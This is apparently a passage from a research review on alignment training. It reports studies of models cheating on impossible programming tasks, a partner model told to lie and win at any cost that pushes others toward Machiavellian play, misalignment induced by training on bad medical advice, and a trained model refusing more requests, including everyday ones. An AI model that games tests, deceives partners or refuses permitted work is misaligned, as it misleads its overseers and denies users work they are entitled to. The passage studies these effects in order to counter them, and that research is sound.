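A developer could also try to make good behavior spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A baseline model got the same amount of training without these conversations. The treated model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

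A second experiment used only conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14 to 40 percent. However, the gain on a general test of misalignment, from 84 to 88 percent, could easily be due to chance.

The most informative control used the original mix of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It produced no significant gains, so the gains from the original training depended on rewarding good conduct, not just on exposure to difficult situations.

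Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The treated model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, and 2.7 percent of everyday requests, compared with 1.5 percent. But when neither model refused, the treated one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

It also worsened less when the researchers trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on the general misalignment test fell by 8 points, compared with 36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. That comparison can't show whether the good conduct or the extra training protected it.

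These results make it more plausible that the effects of training a model to cooperate could spread, as the effects of selfish training may. But none of the evaluations the paper names is a social dilemma. The closest is Machiavelli, a set of text adventures in which harmful actions can earn more points, and the treated model did better on it. Many of the other tests concern honesty, which the training rewarded directly, so honesty about health could carry over to programming without making a model more generous with money.

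Rewarding a model for cooperation in a game, measured by the two players' combined points, might teach it only which move gives the largest total rather than good conduct more broadly. Researchers could test this by rewarding one copy of the model for fair play and another for correct arithmetic on the same payoff tables, then testing both on honesty and sharing.

### Remedies tested in social dilemmas

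Researchers tested three remedies on code, advice and similar tasks: inoculation, mixing in good examples, and rewarding good conduct in another field. Applying those results to selfish play is an extrapolation. Researchers have tested two other remedies in social dilemmas, both of which change the reward. Moral rewards partly undid selfish play, and Advantage Alignment prevented much of it. Neither experiment tested whether the model also behaved better outside games.

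A third remedy uses only prompts. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), groups of three models talked and then played five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. One model in each group had only a basic prompt and answered personality questions before and after. In some games, one of its partners was told to lie and win by any means. The researchers tried repeating the basic prompt at every turn, either alone or with statements the model had strongly agreed with beforehand, such as one about treating people kindly. The table shows changes in the model's scores, in percentage points.

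| | Three basic players | One malicious player | Prompt repeated | Prompt and statements repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, agreeableness | −9 | −15 | −29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Machiavellianism | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, agreeableness | −17 | −32 | −46 | −6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Machiavellianism | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |

The other two models changed less or in mixed directions. Repeating the prompt probably made things worse because it began "You are a competitive game player", so each repetition was another cue to compete.

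The added statements may be a weaker remedy than they appear, because they came from the same collection as the personality questions. A model that has just read that it values kindness will naturally agree when asked whether it does. The experiment also never changed the models' parameters, so it tested only drift within a conversation, which would end when a new conversation began. A better test would give the same statements to a model trained to defect and count how many coins it gives away.
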